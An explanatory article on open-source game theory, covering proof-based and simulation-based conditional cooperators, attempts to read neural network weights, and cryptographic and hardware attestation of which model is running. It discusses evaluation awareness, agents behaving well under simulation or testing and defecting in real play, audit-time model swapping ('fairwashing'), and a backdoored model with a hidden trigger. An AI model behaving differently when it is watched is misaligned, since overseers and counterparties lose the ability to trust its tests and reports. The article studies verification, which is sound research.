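# What AI agents lose and gain by making themselves inspectable to rivals

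## Agents that read each other before they act

Open-source game theory is the study of agents that can inspect one another's decision rules before they act. Most game theory assumes that players know the rules and payoffs but cannot see how the other players make decisions. That assumption is doubtful for software, because one program can read another's code. *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (Critch, Dennis and Russell, 2022) named the field and also applied it to human institutions, since one company can read another's bylaws. With AI agents, the inspected material may be source code or the weights of a neural network, which are the numbers that training adjusts and that determine what the network computes.

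An agent can make some bargains only if other agents can inspect it. The standard demonstration uses the prisoner's dilemma, a simple game in which two players fail to cooperate even though both would benefit.

### The Prisoner's Dilemma

Two programmers each decide whether to open some private disk space to public use. Both gain if both open it, but each would most like to keep their own disk closed while using the other's. The example comes from Tennenholtz's *Program Equilibrium* (2004). Opening the disk counts as cooperating and keeping it closed as defecting. The payoffs below come from *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026), with the first programmer's payoff first in each cell.

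| | Second cooperates | Second defects |
|---|---|---|
| First cooperates | 2, 2 | −1, 3 |
| First defects | 3, −1 | 0, 0 |

If the second programmer cooperates, the first earns 3 by defecting and 2 by cooperating. If the second defects, the first earns 0 by defecting and −1 by cooperating. Defecting earns one point more either way, so the first programmer doesn't need to guess what the second will do. The second is in the same position, so both defect and earn 0, although each would have earned 2 if both had cooperated.

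The two players play the game only once, so neither can punish a defection in a later round. Promises do not help, because a player still gains a point by breaking one. Knowing what the other player will do does not help either. A player who knew the other would cooperate would still defect, to score 3 points instead of 2. This calculation changes only if one player's action depends on what the other has arranged to do.

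Ordinary commercial contracts create that kind of dependence by making each party's duty to perform conditional on the other's. Price-matching clauses do too. According to *Voluntary Commitments Lead to Efficiency*, in markets with few sellers they make the monopoly price every seller's best choice. Customers lose as a result, so "cooperation" in this literature means only that the players gain. Duclaux and colleagues study the Prisoner's Dilemma as a model of collusion, in which two AI agents that ought to report on each other keep quiet.

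### Programs that take programs as input

In a program game, each programmer submits a program instead of picking an action directly. Each program receives the text of the other as input and returns "cooperate" or "defect". Choosing a program is thus a move in a larger game. A pair of programs (p₁, p₂) is a program equilibrium if neither player can earn more by replacing their own program while the other's stays the same. For the first player, this means U₁(p₁, p₂) ≥ U₁(q, p₂) for every program q, where U₁ is the first player's payoff when the programs run. *Program equilibrium* (van der Hoek, Witteveen and Wooldridge, 2011) traces the idea to a 1988 article by Howard and credits Tennenholtz with developing it further formally.

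Tennenholtz's example is a program that cooperates if the other program's text is identical to its own and defects otherwise. When both players submit it, the texts match and each player gets 2. A player who submits anything else can get at most 0, because the other player's program will defect. Neither player gains by switching, so mutual cooperation is an equilibrium of a game played only once.

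This works only if the program is also a commitment, a rule that the agent follows even when it would gain at that moment by breaking it. If the programmer could step in after the comparison and defect by hand, the other side would have no reason to rely on what it had read.

Tennenholtz also proved a more general result. Every player in a game has a floor, the payoff that the others cannot push them below however they play. Any outcome that the players can reach by their choice of strategies, and that gives each of them at least their floor, is the outcome of some program equilibrium. Mutual readability therefore makes agreements possible but does not determine which one the players will reach. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, where the floor is 0, mutual cooperation qualifies, but mutual defection remains an equilibrium outcome too. Lopsided deals also qualify. If the first player always cooperates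 and the second does so half the time, they average 0.5 and 2.5, and a suitable pair of programs can sustain this outcome in equilibrium.

With the copy-matching program, two programmers who both want the deal but name a variable differently get 0 each, so they would have to agree on the exact text beforehand. Oesterheld (2018), in *Robust program equilibrium*, instead has a program simulate its opponent and base its move on the result. Two such programs might simulate each other forever, but Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) explain in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* that a small chance at each level of acting without simulating eventually ends the chain of simulations. The other approach, which bears most directly on checking, replaces simulation with proof.

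### DupocBot

DupocBot, short for "defect unless proof of cooperation", searches through formal proofs up to some maximum length (its proof budget) for one showing that its opponent will cooperate with it. It cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise. Its choice depends on what the opponent's code provably does, not on how the code is worded. DupocBot is the standard example of a conditional cooperator, an agent that cooperates only when it has evidence that the other agent will.

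No opponent can exploit DupocBot. It cooperates only when it has a proof that the opponent cooperates, and a sound proof system proves only true statements, so DupocBot never gets the −1 that comes from cooperating with a defector. This also limits opponents to a payoff of 2, which they get when both sides cooperate. If DupocBot defects, they get 0 at best.

When DupocBot plays a copy of itself, both copies cooperate if their proof budget is large enough. This result is harder to see, because each copy cooperates only after finding a proof that the other will. Such a proof would seem to have to contain another proof, and so on without end, in which case no finite search could find it and both copies would defect. When Critch and colleagues put the question to about 100 computer science graduate students and faculty over several talks, around 95% wrongly guessed defection after some five minutes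 of discussion.

The explanation rests on a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. Roughly, whenever a proof system can show that a statement would be true if it had a proof, it can also prove the statement. "Both DupocBots cooperate" is such a statement, because a short enough proof of it would make both bots cooperate.

The argument avoids the endless regress by using a sentence that refers to itself. Let Ψ be the sentence "if Ψ has a proof, both programs cooperate". Logicians have a method for constructing such sentences. Suppose Ψ had a proof. The programs could check it and so prove that Ψ has a proof. Together with Ψ itself, this would give them a proof that both cooperate, and a DupocBot cooperates when it finds such a proof. So if Ψ has a proof, both programs cooperate. This is what Ψ states, so we have proved Ψ. Since Ψ has a proof, both programs cooperate. The formal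 version of this argument has finite length, and each program's search finds it.

So two DupocBots earn 2 each, and the pair is a program equilibrium because nobody can earn more than 2 against a DupocBot. Duclaux and colleagues have written out the theory in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof, and the result holds there too.

The same logic can work against the players. CupodBot reverses the default and cooperates unless it finds a proof that the opponent will defect. Critch and colleagues proved that two CupodBots with large budgets defect against each other, even though CupodBot looks like the friendlier program, because "both defect" is now the statement that makes itself true. They also conjectured that DupocBot would defect against CupodBot while CupodBot cooperated, and Duclaux and colleagues proved this for their proof system. CupodBot gets −1 in that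 match despite being entirely open to inspection, so the effect of being inspectable depends a good deal on which rule an agent reveals.

### Visible is not the same as readable

An opponent may always cooperate but have code so tangled that no proof of this fits within DupocBot's budget. DupocBot then defects, and the opponent gets −1 even though its code was open to inspection. Critch and colleagues write that agents made of "spaghetti code" go unrewarded. An agent can get 2 from a DupocBot only by cooperating in a way that the DupocBot can verify.

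An agent is transparent if others can access its code, weights or rule. It is legible if another agent (a reader) can work out and check its relevant behaviour from the material available. An agent may be opaque because it hides its rule, or because it shows a rule that nobody can analyse.

Current neural networks are mostly opaque in the second way. On 29 October 2026, Mistral put the weights of Mistral Large 4 on the model-sharing site Hugging Face (Stanciuc 2026, *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model*). Anyone can download all trillion weights, but nobody can tell from them whether the model would keep a bargain.

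That claim needed retesting in November 2026, when researchers at MIT reported that OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra could look at the raw weights of small networks and tell what each one did. *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming* (Goworek, Hickey and colleagues, 2026) describes a three-day replication by a team at the Alan Turing Institute in London. Astra correctly named the video game a small network played every time, and did no better than chance when the team shuffled the weights. When the team trained networks on games of its own, Astra recovered where things stood on the board but mostly missed how the game worked. For a whack-a-mole game, it described the nine holes correctly but misidentified the action that hits the mole.

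A rival deciding whether to trust an agent needs to know how it will act, and the results on predicting actions are even weaker. Goworek and colleagues also gave Astra the weights of two language models of 190 million parameters, about one five-thousandth the size of Mistral Large 4. They had poisoned one of the two so that a secret keyword made it produce gibberish. Astra picked out the poisoned model in all 10 runs when the poison had been present throughout training, and in 7 of 10 when it was added at the end, which is too few to rule out luck. Astra never found the keyword or described what the keyword did. They conclude that weight reading is "not yet a way to tell what a trained model will do".

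Other readers make similar mistakes. Ahmed (2026), in *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights*, gave Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 every weight of some image-recognition networks with about 125,000 parameters each. The model did local arithmetic on the weights accurately, but it mistook a network that sorted satellite photographs with 99.57% accuracy for one that recognised animals. Training a model specifically to read weights helps, at least on very small networks. In *Weight Oracles*, Kabra, Venhoff and Schroeder de Witt (2026) built a reader that caught 94% of networks with one common type of hidden trigger, but it also wrongly flagged 20% of the clean ones. Those networks had about 2,000 parameters.

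How well an agent can read a network depends partly on its tools. In the original MIT work, as summarised in *Same Fix, Different Weights* (2026), Astra failed in all four attempts to tell from weights alone which of two small language models was sycophantic, meaning prone to flatter its user. With a tool for viewing the models' attention patterns, it got all three pairs right. In *Computation, not weight access*, Liu and Yang (2026) more cleanly separated the effect of tools from the effect of seeing the weights, using networks that predicted deaths among simulated patients. Without tools, Astra found the relationships they had planted in networks of 353 weights but became unreliable at 3,457. With a calculator, it succeeded in all 39 runs, on networks of up to 38,401 weights. It did just as well when the calculator hid the weights and only let it query the network. For these networks, at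 least, seeing the weights added nothing once Astra could run experiments. Duclaux and colleagues point out that queries can still miss things, because an agent can behave differently on any input that nobody thought to test.

Two networks that play the game Breakout give the clearest contrast. One learned by trial and error and uses nearly all its weights. Astra wrote the other by working out a strategy and then choosing weights to carry it out, and that network uses only about 4% of its weights. Goworek and colleagues asked Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 to translate the written network back into ordinary code without running it. Each finished within about six minutes, and both translations chose the same move as the network in all 49,189 game positions tested. Publishing either network would make it equally transparent, but the written one is legible because of how Astra made it. The method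 suits tasks that a short program can solve, but on handwritten digits Astra's networks averaged 50% accuracy, against 97% for a trained one.

### What has to balance

Whether legible agents can compete successfully depends on selection as well as on single encounters. Replicator dynamics models selection among agents of several types that meet at random. A type's share of the population grows when it earns more than the population average and shrinks when it earns less. If x is a type's share, f its expected payoff and m the population's mean payoff, the share changes at the rate x(f − m).

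A checkable agent can make deals that other agents can't, but being checkable also has drawbacks. An agent built so that others can understand it may be worse at its work. Checking takes computing time, and the reader also needs attestation, which is evidence that the program it reads is the one actually running. The theorems above assume that it is. In a contest where one side's gain is the other's loss, a predictable player is easier to beat. In a negotiation, a rival that can read the worst terms an agent would accept has little reason to offer better ones. A competitor can also copy the methods it reads.

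The payoffs of the Prisoner's Dilemma allow a rough comparison of these gains and losses for a legible conditional cooperator and an opaque agent that always defects. Against a conditional cooperator able to check its opponent, the legible agent gets 2 and the opaque one 0. Against an agent that cooperates with everybody, the legible agent gets 2 and the opaque one 3. Against plain defectors, both get 0. If p is the share of encounters with conditional cooperators, q the share with indiscriminate ones, and c the total amount that being legible subtracts from the agent's payoff per encounter, the legible agent comes out ahead when 2p > q + c. This estimate is crude because it combines very different losses into one number and treats p as fixed. In fact, selection changes p, since the more conditional cooperators there are, the more the next agent gains by being checkable.

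## What a rival must be able to check

In the estimate 2p > q + c, a legible agent gets 2 points whenever it meets a conditional cooperator that can check it. An agent that cooperates but fails the check gets −1, which is worse than if it had defected. The requirements for passing depend on how the reader checks. A reader can look for a proof of what the agent will do, run the agent and observe what it does, or have a language model read its code.

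### Proof within a budget

A program that searches for proofs must eventually give up, and too small a budget leads to odd results. Critch and colleagues give the example of a CupodBot with a budget of ten characters facing a program that always defects. Proving that this program defects takes more than ten characters, so CupodBot finds no proof and cooperates.

The argument that two DupocBots cooperate ignored this limit. It is only useful if the proof it relies on fits within the budget. Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, supplied a version of Löb's theorem that keeps track of length, and a journal version followed in 2019. It concerns a statement p(k) that depends on a number k, such as "two DupocBots with budget k cooperate". Write Prov(n, p) for "p has a proof of at most n characters". Suppose the proof system can show, for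 every k, that

Prov(f(k), p(k)) → p(k),

where f(k) is some length that grows with k. Then there is a threshold above which the system can prove p(k) outright. Two DupocBots meet the condition with f(k) = k, because each of them cooperates if it finds a proof of cooperation within its budget.

The derivation needs three facts about length. Joining a proof of "if A then B" to a proof of A gives a proof of B, and the joining adds only a constant number of characters. Applying a general theorem to one particular k adds about log k characters, the space it takes to write k down. Finally, if a statement has a proof of n characters, the system can prove that such a proof exists, using some larger number of characters E(n). The steps follow the earlier argument about Ψ, with lengths added:

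1. Pick a length g(k) that grows faster than log k, but slowly enough that E(g(k)) stays well below f(k). Let ψ(k) be the sentence "if ψ(k) has a proof of at most g(k) characters, then p(k)".
2. Suppose ψ(k) has such a proof. The system can then prove that it does, at a cost of E(g(k)) characters. Joining this to ψ(k) itself gives a proof of p(k) of roughly g(k) + E(g(k)) + log k characters, which is less than f(k) once k is large.
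3. By assumption, p(k) is true if it has a proof that short. So if ψ(k) has a proof of at most g(k) characters, p(k) is true. This is exactly ψ(k), so ψ(k) holds.
4. Steps 1 to 3 make up a single proof of fixed length that covers every large k at once. Applying it to one particular k adds about log k characters. For large k the total is below g(k), so ψ(k) does have a proof of at most g(k) characters.
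5. By step 3, p(k) follows.

The budget therefore has to be large enough to verify a proof only a little longer than log k. Logarithms grow very slowly, so a budget of a million takes 20 binary digits to write down and a budget of a trillion takes only 40. Some finite budget is always enough, but the theorem doesn't give its size, which depends heavily on E.

Critch expects E(n) to be roughly proportional to n in a proof system designed for easy checking. Duclaux and colleagues proved a weaker bound for their own system, a polynomial of degree 16, and proving it took 96,000 of the 159,000 lines of their Lean code. This bound is enough for the theorem but would be little help in practice. If the work of verifying a proof really grew as the sixteenth power of its length, k would have to reach about 10³², ignoring constants, before the argument worked.

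Critch proved that any two agents, even with different code and budgets, cooperate if each does so on finding a proof that the other will, provided both budgets are large enough and include an extra allowance that depends on the length of the opponent's code. Even when proofs take little compute to verify, this allowance has to grow somewhat faster than the code. An agent with a fixed budget can therefore rely only on opponents with fairly short programs. A proof is also at least as long as the statement it proves, and that statement has to identify the opponent. For a network with a trillion weights and no shorter description, the statement alone would run to more than a trillion characters.

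Finding the proof takes additional computation. The simplest search tries every string in alphabetical order, and its running time grows exponentially with the length of the proof. Even with an alphabet of two symbols, there are about 10³⁰ strings of 100 characters. Critch and colleagues point out that the theorem holds regardless of the search order. If both programs try the right proof first, they finish in a fraction of a second. An agent that wants others to trust it could therefore supply the proof, so that its reader only has to check it. But a ready-made proof fits only certain implementations, so agents have to trade speed against freedom in how they write their code. Better search will help. Language-model agents wrote most of the Lean code of Duclaux and colleagues in about two months.

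### Cooperation that depends on a failed search

An agent can be short, open to inspection and cooperative, and a DupocBot may still be unable to verify that it will cooperate. Duclaux and colleagues show this with the program CupodTrollBot, which searches for a proof that its opponent is CupodBot itself, defects if it finds one, and otherwise cooperates.

Suppose CupodTrollBot meets DupocBot, and each can search through proofs of up to k characters. CupodTrollBot cooperates whatever the value of k, because DupocBot is not CupodBot and so no proof that it is can exist. The statement that DupocBot needs to prove, "CupodTrollBot cooperates with me", is therefore true. But CupodTrollBot cooperates only because its search finds no proof, so DupocBot needs a proof of at most k characters that a search through all proofs of up to k characters fails.

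A failed search is not always easy to confirm. Suppose a program playing against a copy of itself searches for a proof of up to k characters that it will defect. It cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise. If it found a proof, it would cooperate, and the proof system would have proved something false. A sound system never does this, so the search fails and the program defects. "This program defects" is therefore true but has no proof of k characters or fewer. A short enough confirmation that the search failed would yield such a proof, so no confirmation that short can exist.

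Whether DupocBot can find the proof it needs about CupodTrollBot depends on how briefly their proof system can prove its own consistency up to a given length. A contradiction lets the system prove anything in a few more lines, so a proof that a search up to some length found nothing also proves that the system has no contradiction up to about that length. For any given n, the system can prove that it contains no contradiction of up to n characters, because this is a finite check. Such a proof must be at least as long as some fixed positive power of n, but whether one of about n characters exists is an open question, which Duclaux and colleagues call the bounded consistency problem.

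If DupocBot's proof fits within its budget, both programs cooperate and get 2 each. If it doesn't, DupocBot defects and gets 3, while CupodTrollBot gets −1. The reader therefore gains from failing to verify the agent, and the agent bears the loss. A reader with a much larger budget than CupodTrollBot's could find a proof by brute force, since one of some length always exists. We don't yet know whether a reader can find one when it and the agent have similar power, as rivals usually do.

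The same problem affects PrudentBot, a less contrived program than CupodTrollBot. PrudentBot cooperates only if it can prove that its opponent cooperates with it and would defect against a program that always defects. The second condition lets PrudentBot take 3 points from programs that always cooperate, while DupocBot gets only 2. However, DupocBot defects against defectors only because its search for a proof of their cooperation fails, so PrudentBot again has to prove that a search fails. PrudentBot and DupocBot both cooperate if that proof fits within the search limit and both defect if it doesn't. The same is true of two PrudentBots. Of the 78 pairings of twelve programs that Duclaux and colleagues worked out in full, nine depend on this open problem.

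If a designer wants proof-based readers to trust an agent, it is safer to have the agent cooperate because of something it finds. Cooperation by default, when a search finds nothing, is much harder to verify.

### Running the opponent

Oesterheld likes the proof-based approach but doubts that anyone can prove things about many real programs (interview in Filan 2026, *49*, an episode of an AI safety research podcast). Oesterheld's own program avoids proofs. With a small probability ε, it cooperates without examining its opponent's code. Otherwise, it runs that code with itself as the opponent's input and copies the resulting move. This resembles tit for tat, a strategy for repeated games that cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's last move, but here the program simulates the earlier rounds.

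When two copies of the program meet, the chain of simulations ends at the first level that cooperates without simulating its opponent. Every level above repeats that move, so both programs always cooperate.

The payoffs of the Prisoner's Dilemma used here show why an opponent would want to cooperate too. In that game, cooperating costs a player 1 point and gives the other player 3. If the opponent cooperates with probability r, Oesterheld's program cooperates with probability ε + (1 − ε)r. The opponent's average payoff is then

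3[ε + (1 − ε)r] − r = 3ε + (2 − 3ε)r,

which increases with r as long as ε is below 2/3. With ε = 0.01, an opponent gets 2 by always cooperating and 0.03 by always defecting. The program itself loses 0.01 on average to a defector, whereas DupocBot never loses anything.

A smaller ε reduces this loss but lengthens the run. The average number of nested simulations between two copies is (1 − ε)/ε, which is 99 for ε = 0.01 and 999 for ε = 0.001. Each simulation is a complete run of a program, so this could take a lot of computation if the programs are large AI models. Filan objected that most of these simulations achieve nothing, and Oesterheld agreed. He suggested that a program could recognise an opponent of its own type and work out the result directly, much as a compiler simplifies code before it runs.

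This method requires much less of the opponent's code than proof does. Nobody has to understand the code, which could be a large neural network, as long as the reader can run it. It does have to finish running, act in a simulation as it would in the real game, and avoid running too many simulations of its own. If each simulation can start two more, each with probability 1 − ε, it starts 2 − 2ε on average. When ε is below one half, this average is more than one, so the simulations can multiply forever.

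The limit on simulations is a problem in games with three or more players, where a program may need to simulate several others. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* solves this by giving all the programs a shared sequence of random numbers, which fixes in advance how deep the simulations go. The programs then halt with probability 1, but for small ε their expected running time is infinite, because each level multiplies the number of simulations by at least the number of players. Most of these simulations are duplicates, so if the programs store and reuse results, the expected time becomes finite and polynomial in 1/ε.

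Without shared random numbers, simulation cannot sustain every deal that copy-matching programs can. In one of the paper's examples, three pirates get 10 gold pieces each if they all cooperate. A pirate whose program defects at random three times in four can average at least 10.65, no matter how the other two programs respond. Those two programs each simulate the defector with their own random numbers, so they often detect its defection at different times and fail to punish it together.

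Simulation also makes it hard to tell a conditional cooperator from an indiscriminate one. A program would have to run its opponent twice, once to see how it responds to cooperation and once to defection, and the second run makes the number of simulations explode again. Oesterheld's program therefore cooperates with programs that always cooperate, and gets 2 when it could have got 3 by defecting. PrudentBot has a similar difficulty because it also has to establish what its opponent would do in a different match.

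An agent doesn't have to know in advance which of these methods its rival uses. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022) shows that a simulating program and a proof-based one cooperate, and Oesterheld, who wrote it, explained why to Filan. In the simplest case, the proof-based program looks for a proof that if it cooperates, its opponent will too. This is easy to prove because the simulating program copies its opponent's move, so the proof-based program cooperates. The simulation then shows the proof-based program cooperating, so the simulating program cooperates too.

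### Reading by language models

A language model can read code without running it or proving anything about it. *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) measured how well this works with SPARC, a benchmark of 239 Python strategies for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. The model reads a strategy's code and predicts whether the strategy will cooperate in all ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperates. The researchers ran the programs to find the correct answers.

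Names and comments in code can reveal what it does or mislead the reader. Oesterheld told Filan about an early tournament in which many programs looked for particular words in their opponents' code. He thought the winner contained the right words and defected anyway. To see how far models rely on such cues, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner tested two altered versions of each strategy. The masked version has no comments and uses meaningless class names. The obfuscated version replaces every name with a random string but keeps the logic unchanged. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for six of the twelve models. The first two reason step by step by design, and the last four did so because they were prompted to.

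| Model | Plain | Masked | Obfuscated |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 87.6 | 88.0 | 84.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 82.6 | 84.2 | 83.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 86.3 | 87.6 | 81.7 |
| GPT-4.1 | 85.1 | 85.1 | 83.8 |
| GPT-4.1 Nano | 82.2 | 78.8 | 68.9 |
| Qwen 2.5 (7B) | 75.1 | 75.1 | 65.6 |

Obfuscation lowered the stronger models' scores by less than five percentage points, so they were mostly following the logic of the code. The two small models' scores fell by about 10 and 13 points. Mistral Small, a 24-billion-parameter model, got 40.2% of the plain programs right when it answered immediately and 79.7% when it reasoned first. All the models did significantly worse on programs that use randomness. Current models are much stronger than these, so the scores are probably well below what a reader could achieve today.

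In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a 12% error rate may be low enough to make cooperation the better choice. Suppose a reader cooperates if it predicts that the other agent will and defects otherwise, and its predictions are right with probability s for both cooperators and defectors. An agent that cooperates then gets an average payoff of 3s − 1, and one that defects gets 3(1 − s), so cooperating is better whenever s is above 2/3. At 88% accuracy, a cooperator averages 1.64 and a defector 0.36.

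This calculation assumes that the reader's mistakes are accidental. Nobody wrote the SPARC strategies to fool a language model. A rival that knew which defecting programs the reader mistakes for cooperators would submit one of those, and the average accuracy would no longer matter. Mild evidence suggests that such deception is harder than it sounds. When Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner told agents built on the model Kimi K2 to mislead opponents through their code, the agents did not score much better than those opponents. But this result comes from a single model, and a stronger one might do better.

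### Changes that nobody can see

Duclaux and colleagues worked out what happens in the worst case, when a rival can always find a program that looks right but takes whatever action the rival wants. In their model, each program receives a signal about its opponent, which may reveal everything, nothing or something in between. A player has undetectable deviations if, whatever program they submit and whatever signal it receives, they could switch to a program that looks the same to the opponent and takes any action they choose.

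If both players have undetectable deviations, inspection provably leaves the game with the same pure equilibrium outcomes as the original. A pure equilibrium is one in which neither player picks a program at random. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the only such outcome is mutual defection.

In any pure program equilibrium, each player's action must be a best response to the other's, just as in the game without inspection. If one player could gain by changing their action while the other's stayed the same, that player could switch to a program that looks identical but takes the better action. The other player's program would receive the same signal and respond in the same way, so the player who switched would gain, and the original programs could not have been in equilibrium. Conversely, every pure equilibrium of the original game is also the outcome of a program equilibrium, because the players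 can submit programs that ignore their signals and play it.

The argument applies to each player separately, so in the Prisoner's Dilemma one player whose deviations can't be detected is enough to rule out cooperation. That player defects in every pure equilibrium. The other player would then get −1 by cooperating but can guarantee itself at least 0 by submitting a program that always defects, so it defects too. An honest agent therefore gains nothing by making itself inspectable if its rival can secretly change its own behaviour.

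Full access to the code removes undetectable deviations, provided that attestation ties the code to the running program. Any change to published network weights is also visible, so the theorem doesn't apply to them. A reader could insist on an exact copy of weights it already trusts, but if it can't tell cooperative weights from defecting ones, it has no basis for trusting any others.

The theorem applies most directly to black-box tests, in which a rival can query an agent but not look inside it, because the rival can't see changes in the agent's behaviour on untested inputs. More tests don't help if the agent can still tell them apart from the real encounter. Duclaux and colleagues note that testing can deter defection only if the agent cannot tell whether an input is a test. This is why researchers worry about evaluation awareness, the ability of some AI systems to recognise when they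 are being tested.

Oesterheld's program is a kind of black-box test, and it works because the opponent gets the same input in the simulation as in the real game. An opponent that could recognise a simulation, for example by noticing that it has no network connection, could cooperate in every simulation and defect in the real game.

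## Proving that the disclosed program is the one that runs

An agent's owner could publish a DupocBot, let every rival check it, and then run a program that always defects. This takes no clever code, and none of the methods in the previous section would catch it, because the rivals would have read the wrong program. Companies that sell access to AI models can already do something similar. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli et al., 2026) describes "fairwashing", in which a provider serves users a biased model and substitutes an unbiased one during an audit.

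A rival that wants to rely on a published program needs evidence for two claims. The execution claim, "this model produced this output", concerns a single run. The behaviour claim, "this model will behave in this way", covers future runs, often on inputs that nobody has tried. Evidence for one claim is easy to mistake for evidence for the other. A proof that Mistral Large 4 produced a certain move does not show what move it will make next, and a theorem about DupocBot does not show that anyone is running it.

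### Cryptographic proofs of a single run

A zero-knowledge proof shows that someone did a calculation correctly without revealing the private numbers that went into it. Wang (2026), in *NanoZK*, applies the idea to language models, which process text through a stack of layers. The procedure has four steps:

1. The owner publishes a commitment to the weights, which is a short fingerprint computed from all of them. Changing any weight changes the fingerprint, and nobody can feasibly find other weights that match it.
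2. The owner runs the model on the agreed input and also commits to the numbers that each layer passes to the next.
3. For every layer, the owner produces a proof that the layer's output follows from its input and the committed weights.
4. The reader checks each layer's proof against the published fingerprint. It also checks that each layer started from the numbers that the previous layer produced, and that the last layer's output is the answer it received.

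The reader never sees the weights. For a 32-layer model, according to Wang, a false answer has at most about a 3 × 10⁻³⁷ chance of passing verification, given standard cryptographic assumptions.

The main burden on the owner is computing time. Proof systems add expensive cryptographic operations to every elementary step of the calculation, and Anchuri and colleagues put the typical overhead at a thousandfold or more. The table gives the computing time for one pass through a model. For GPT-2 Small, which has 124 million parameters, Wang projected the proving times from measurements on smaller circuits. Anchuri and colleagues timed zkLLM, an earlier proof system, on a consumer graphics card. The last row is their own method, which needs less computation because it checks only a sample of the calculation.

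| Method and model | Time to prove | Proof size | Time to verify |
|---|---|---|---|
| NanoZK, GPT-2 Small | 14 min, or 2 min on 12 GPUs | 83 KB | 3.4 s for one layer's attention, at a third of full width |
| zkLLM, Llama-2-7B | 388 s | 183 KB | 2.36 s |
| Sampling, Llama-2-7B | 5.8 ms | about 3.4 MB | 12 ms |

An ordinary run takes milliseconds per token (a word or part of one). *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) reports 5.5 milliseconds per token for a model with 8 billion parameters serving 64 requests at once on Nvidia's B200 chip. *DiFR* (2025) cites a proof system that needs about 2,646 seconds per token for Llama-2-7B, nearly half a million times as long. The hardware differs, so this ratio is only a rough comparison.

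*DiFR* also repeats an estimate that zkLLM would take 18 days to prove a 2,000-token answer from a 13-billion-parameter model, at 803 seconds per pass. This is probably too pessimistic, because it assumes a separate proof for every token. A language model can process a finished text in one pass, so one proof could cover the whole answer, provided the owner fixes any random choices in advance. An agent that only has to prove its decision to cooperate might therefore need minutes. That is far too slow for an agent that trades every second, but it would hardly matter in a negotiation that lasts a week. Wang focuses on medical and legal decisions and audits, and excludes live conversation. Some of the work also has to be done only once. *zkLLMPoT* (2026), which covers proofs of how a model was trained, notes that later audits can reuse the commitment to published weights.

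This kind of proof shows only that the published model produced the move, and it arrives after the model has chosen that move. It helps a rival only if the rules of the encounter cancel any move that comes without a valid proof. The rules must also fix the input. Otherwise the owner could add "defect this time" to the prompt and still prove that the published model produced the move. If the model chooses its words partly at random, the owner could also run it repeatedly until it defects, then submit the proof of that run.

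Hiding the weights protects an agent from copying, but it also stops the rival from reading them, so the rival has to rely on someone else who has examined the model with that fingerprint. Anchuri and colleagues suggest using a proof this way, to show that a certified model is the one in service.

### Checking only a sample

The sampling method of Anchuri and colleagues is much faster because the owner proves very little of the calculation. The owner runs the model and commits to all the internal values. The reader picks one output value at random, and the owner reveals it and the values from the layer below that were used to calculate it. The reader recomputes the chosen value from these and the committed weights, then picks one of the lower values and repeats the check, down to the input. Testing isolated values works less well because two models often differ mainly in their later layers,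 so a check in an early layer would pass even if the owner had run the wrong model.

This method distinguished Llama-2-7B from its chat version, although their weights differ by only about 5%. The researchers also tried to cheat by running one model and inventing internal values that would fit another. In about 3.5 million path checks, no forgery for the Llama model came close to passing. Swapping words in the output and inventing values to match, as an owner would do to turn "cooperate" into "defect", also failed. But the researchers tested only a few natural attacks, and there is no proof that a cleverer one would fail.

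The method is recommended for settings with repeated queries or penalties for cheating. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, secretly defecting against a cooperator gains 1 point. If the reader catches cheating with probability d, the fine must exceed 1/d points to deter it, so a 10% chance of detection requires a fine of more than 10 points. Each check also reveals some of the model's internal values, which is a drawback for an agent that wants to keep its weights secret.

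A simpler option for a rival with the published weights and enough hardware is to rerun the model on the same input. This requires no extra work from the agent, although rounding differences between machines can change the output slightly. If two parties report different results and at least one is honest, a protocol in the same paper can identify the honest one. It narrows the disagreement step by step, and the number of rounds grows only with the logarithm of the model's size.

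### Secure hardware

A secure enclave, or trusted execution environment, is a protected part of a computer that its operator is not supposed to be able to read or alter. Asad and Grunseid describe how one works on a server with Nvidia B200 GPUs, the chips that run the model. The main processor, made by Intel, encrypts the agent's memory with keys that the operating system never has. At launch, the hardware computes a fingerprint of the loaded software and signs it with a key that traces back to the manufacturer. A remote reader receives this signed report and another from the GPU, then checks that both signatures are valid and that the fingerprint matches the published program. The GPU releases the keys for its encrypted connection only after the signatures have been verified.

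This checking at a distance is called remote attestation. To link the attestation to a particular move, the enclave can create a signing key that never leaves it and include the matching public key in its report. If the rival accepts only moves signed with that key, the owner cannot play with a different program from the one attested.

Like a cryptographic proof, remote attestation supports the execution claim, but it can cover more of the agent. Many AI agents consist of a model and ordinary software that writes its prompts and carries out its decisions, and the fingerprint can include both. However, the fingerprint covers only what was present at launch. If the program later accepts new instructions from its owner, its behaviour changes without changing the fingerprint, so a reader has to check whether the code allows this.

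The slowdown can be small. Asad and Grunseid ran the same models on the same machine with protection on and off. A model with 229 billion parameters lost about 1.5% of its speed on four GPUs and about 3% on eight, because the chips have to encrypt the data they send one another. On a single GPU with suitable software, the typical loss was around 1%. Training on eight GPUs slowed more, by 10 to 13%.

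Protection slows poorly adapted software far more. With one widely used serving program, Qwen3-8B lost 34 to 39% of its speed. Normally the GPU works on the next token while the previous one travels back to the main processor, but protection made the GPU wait for each transfer to finish. A software patch removed nearly all of this slowdown. Protection also adds about 12 microseconds to each command the main processor sends the GPU. In a test program that sent 181 commands per token, this made each step 2.4 times as long. Bundling the commands into one cut the slowdown to 4%.

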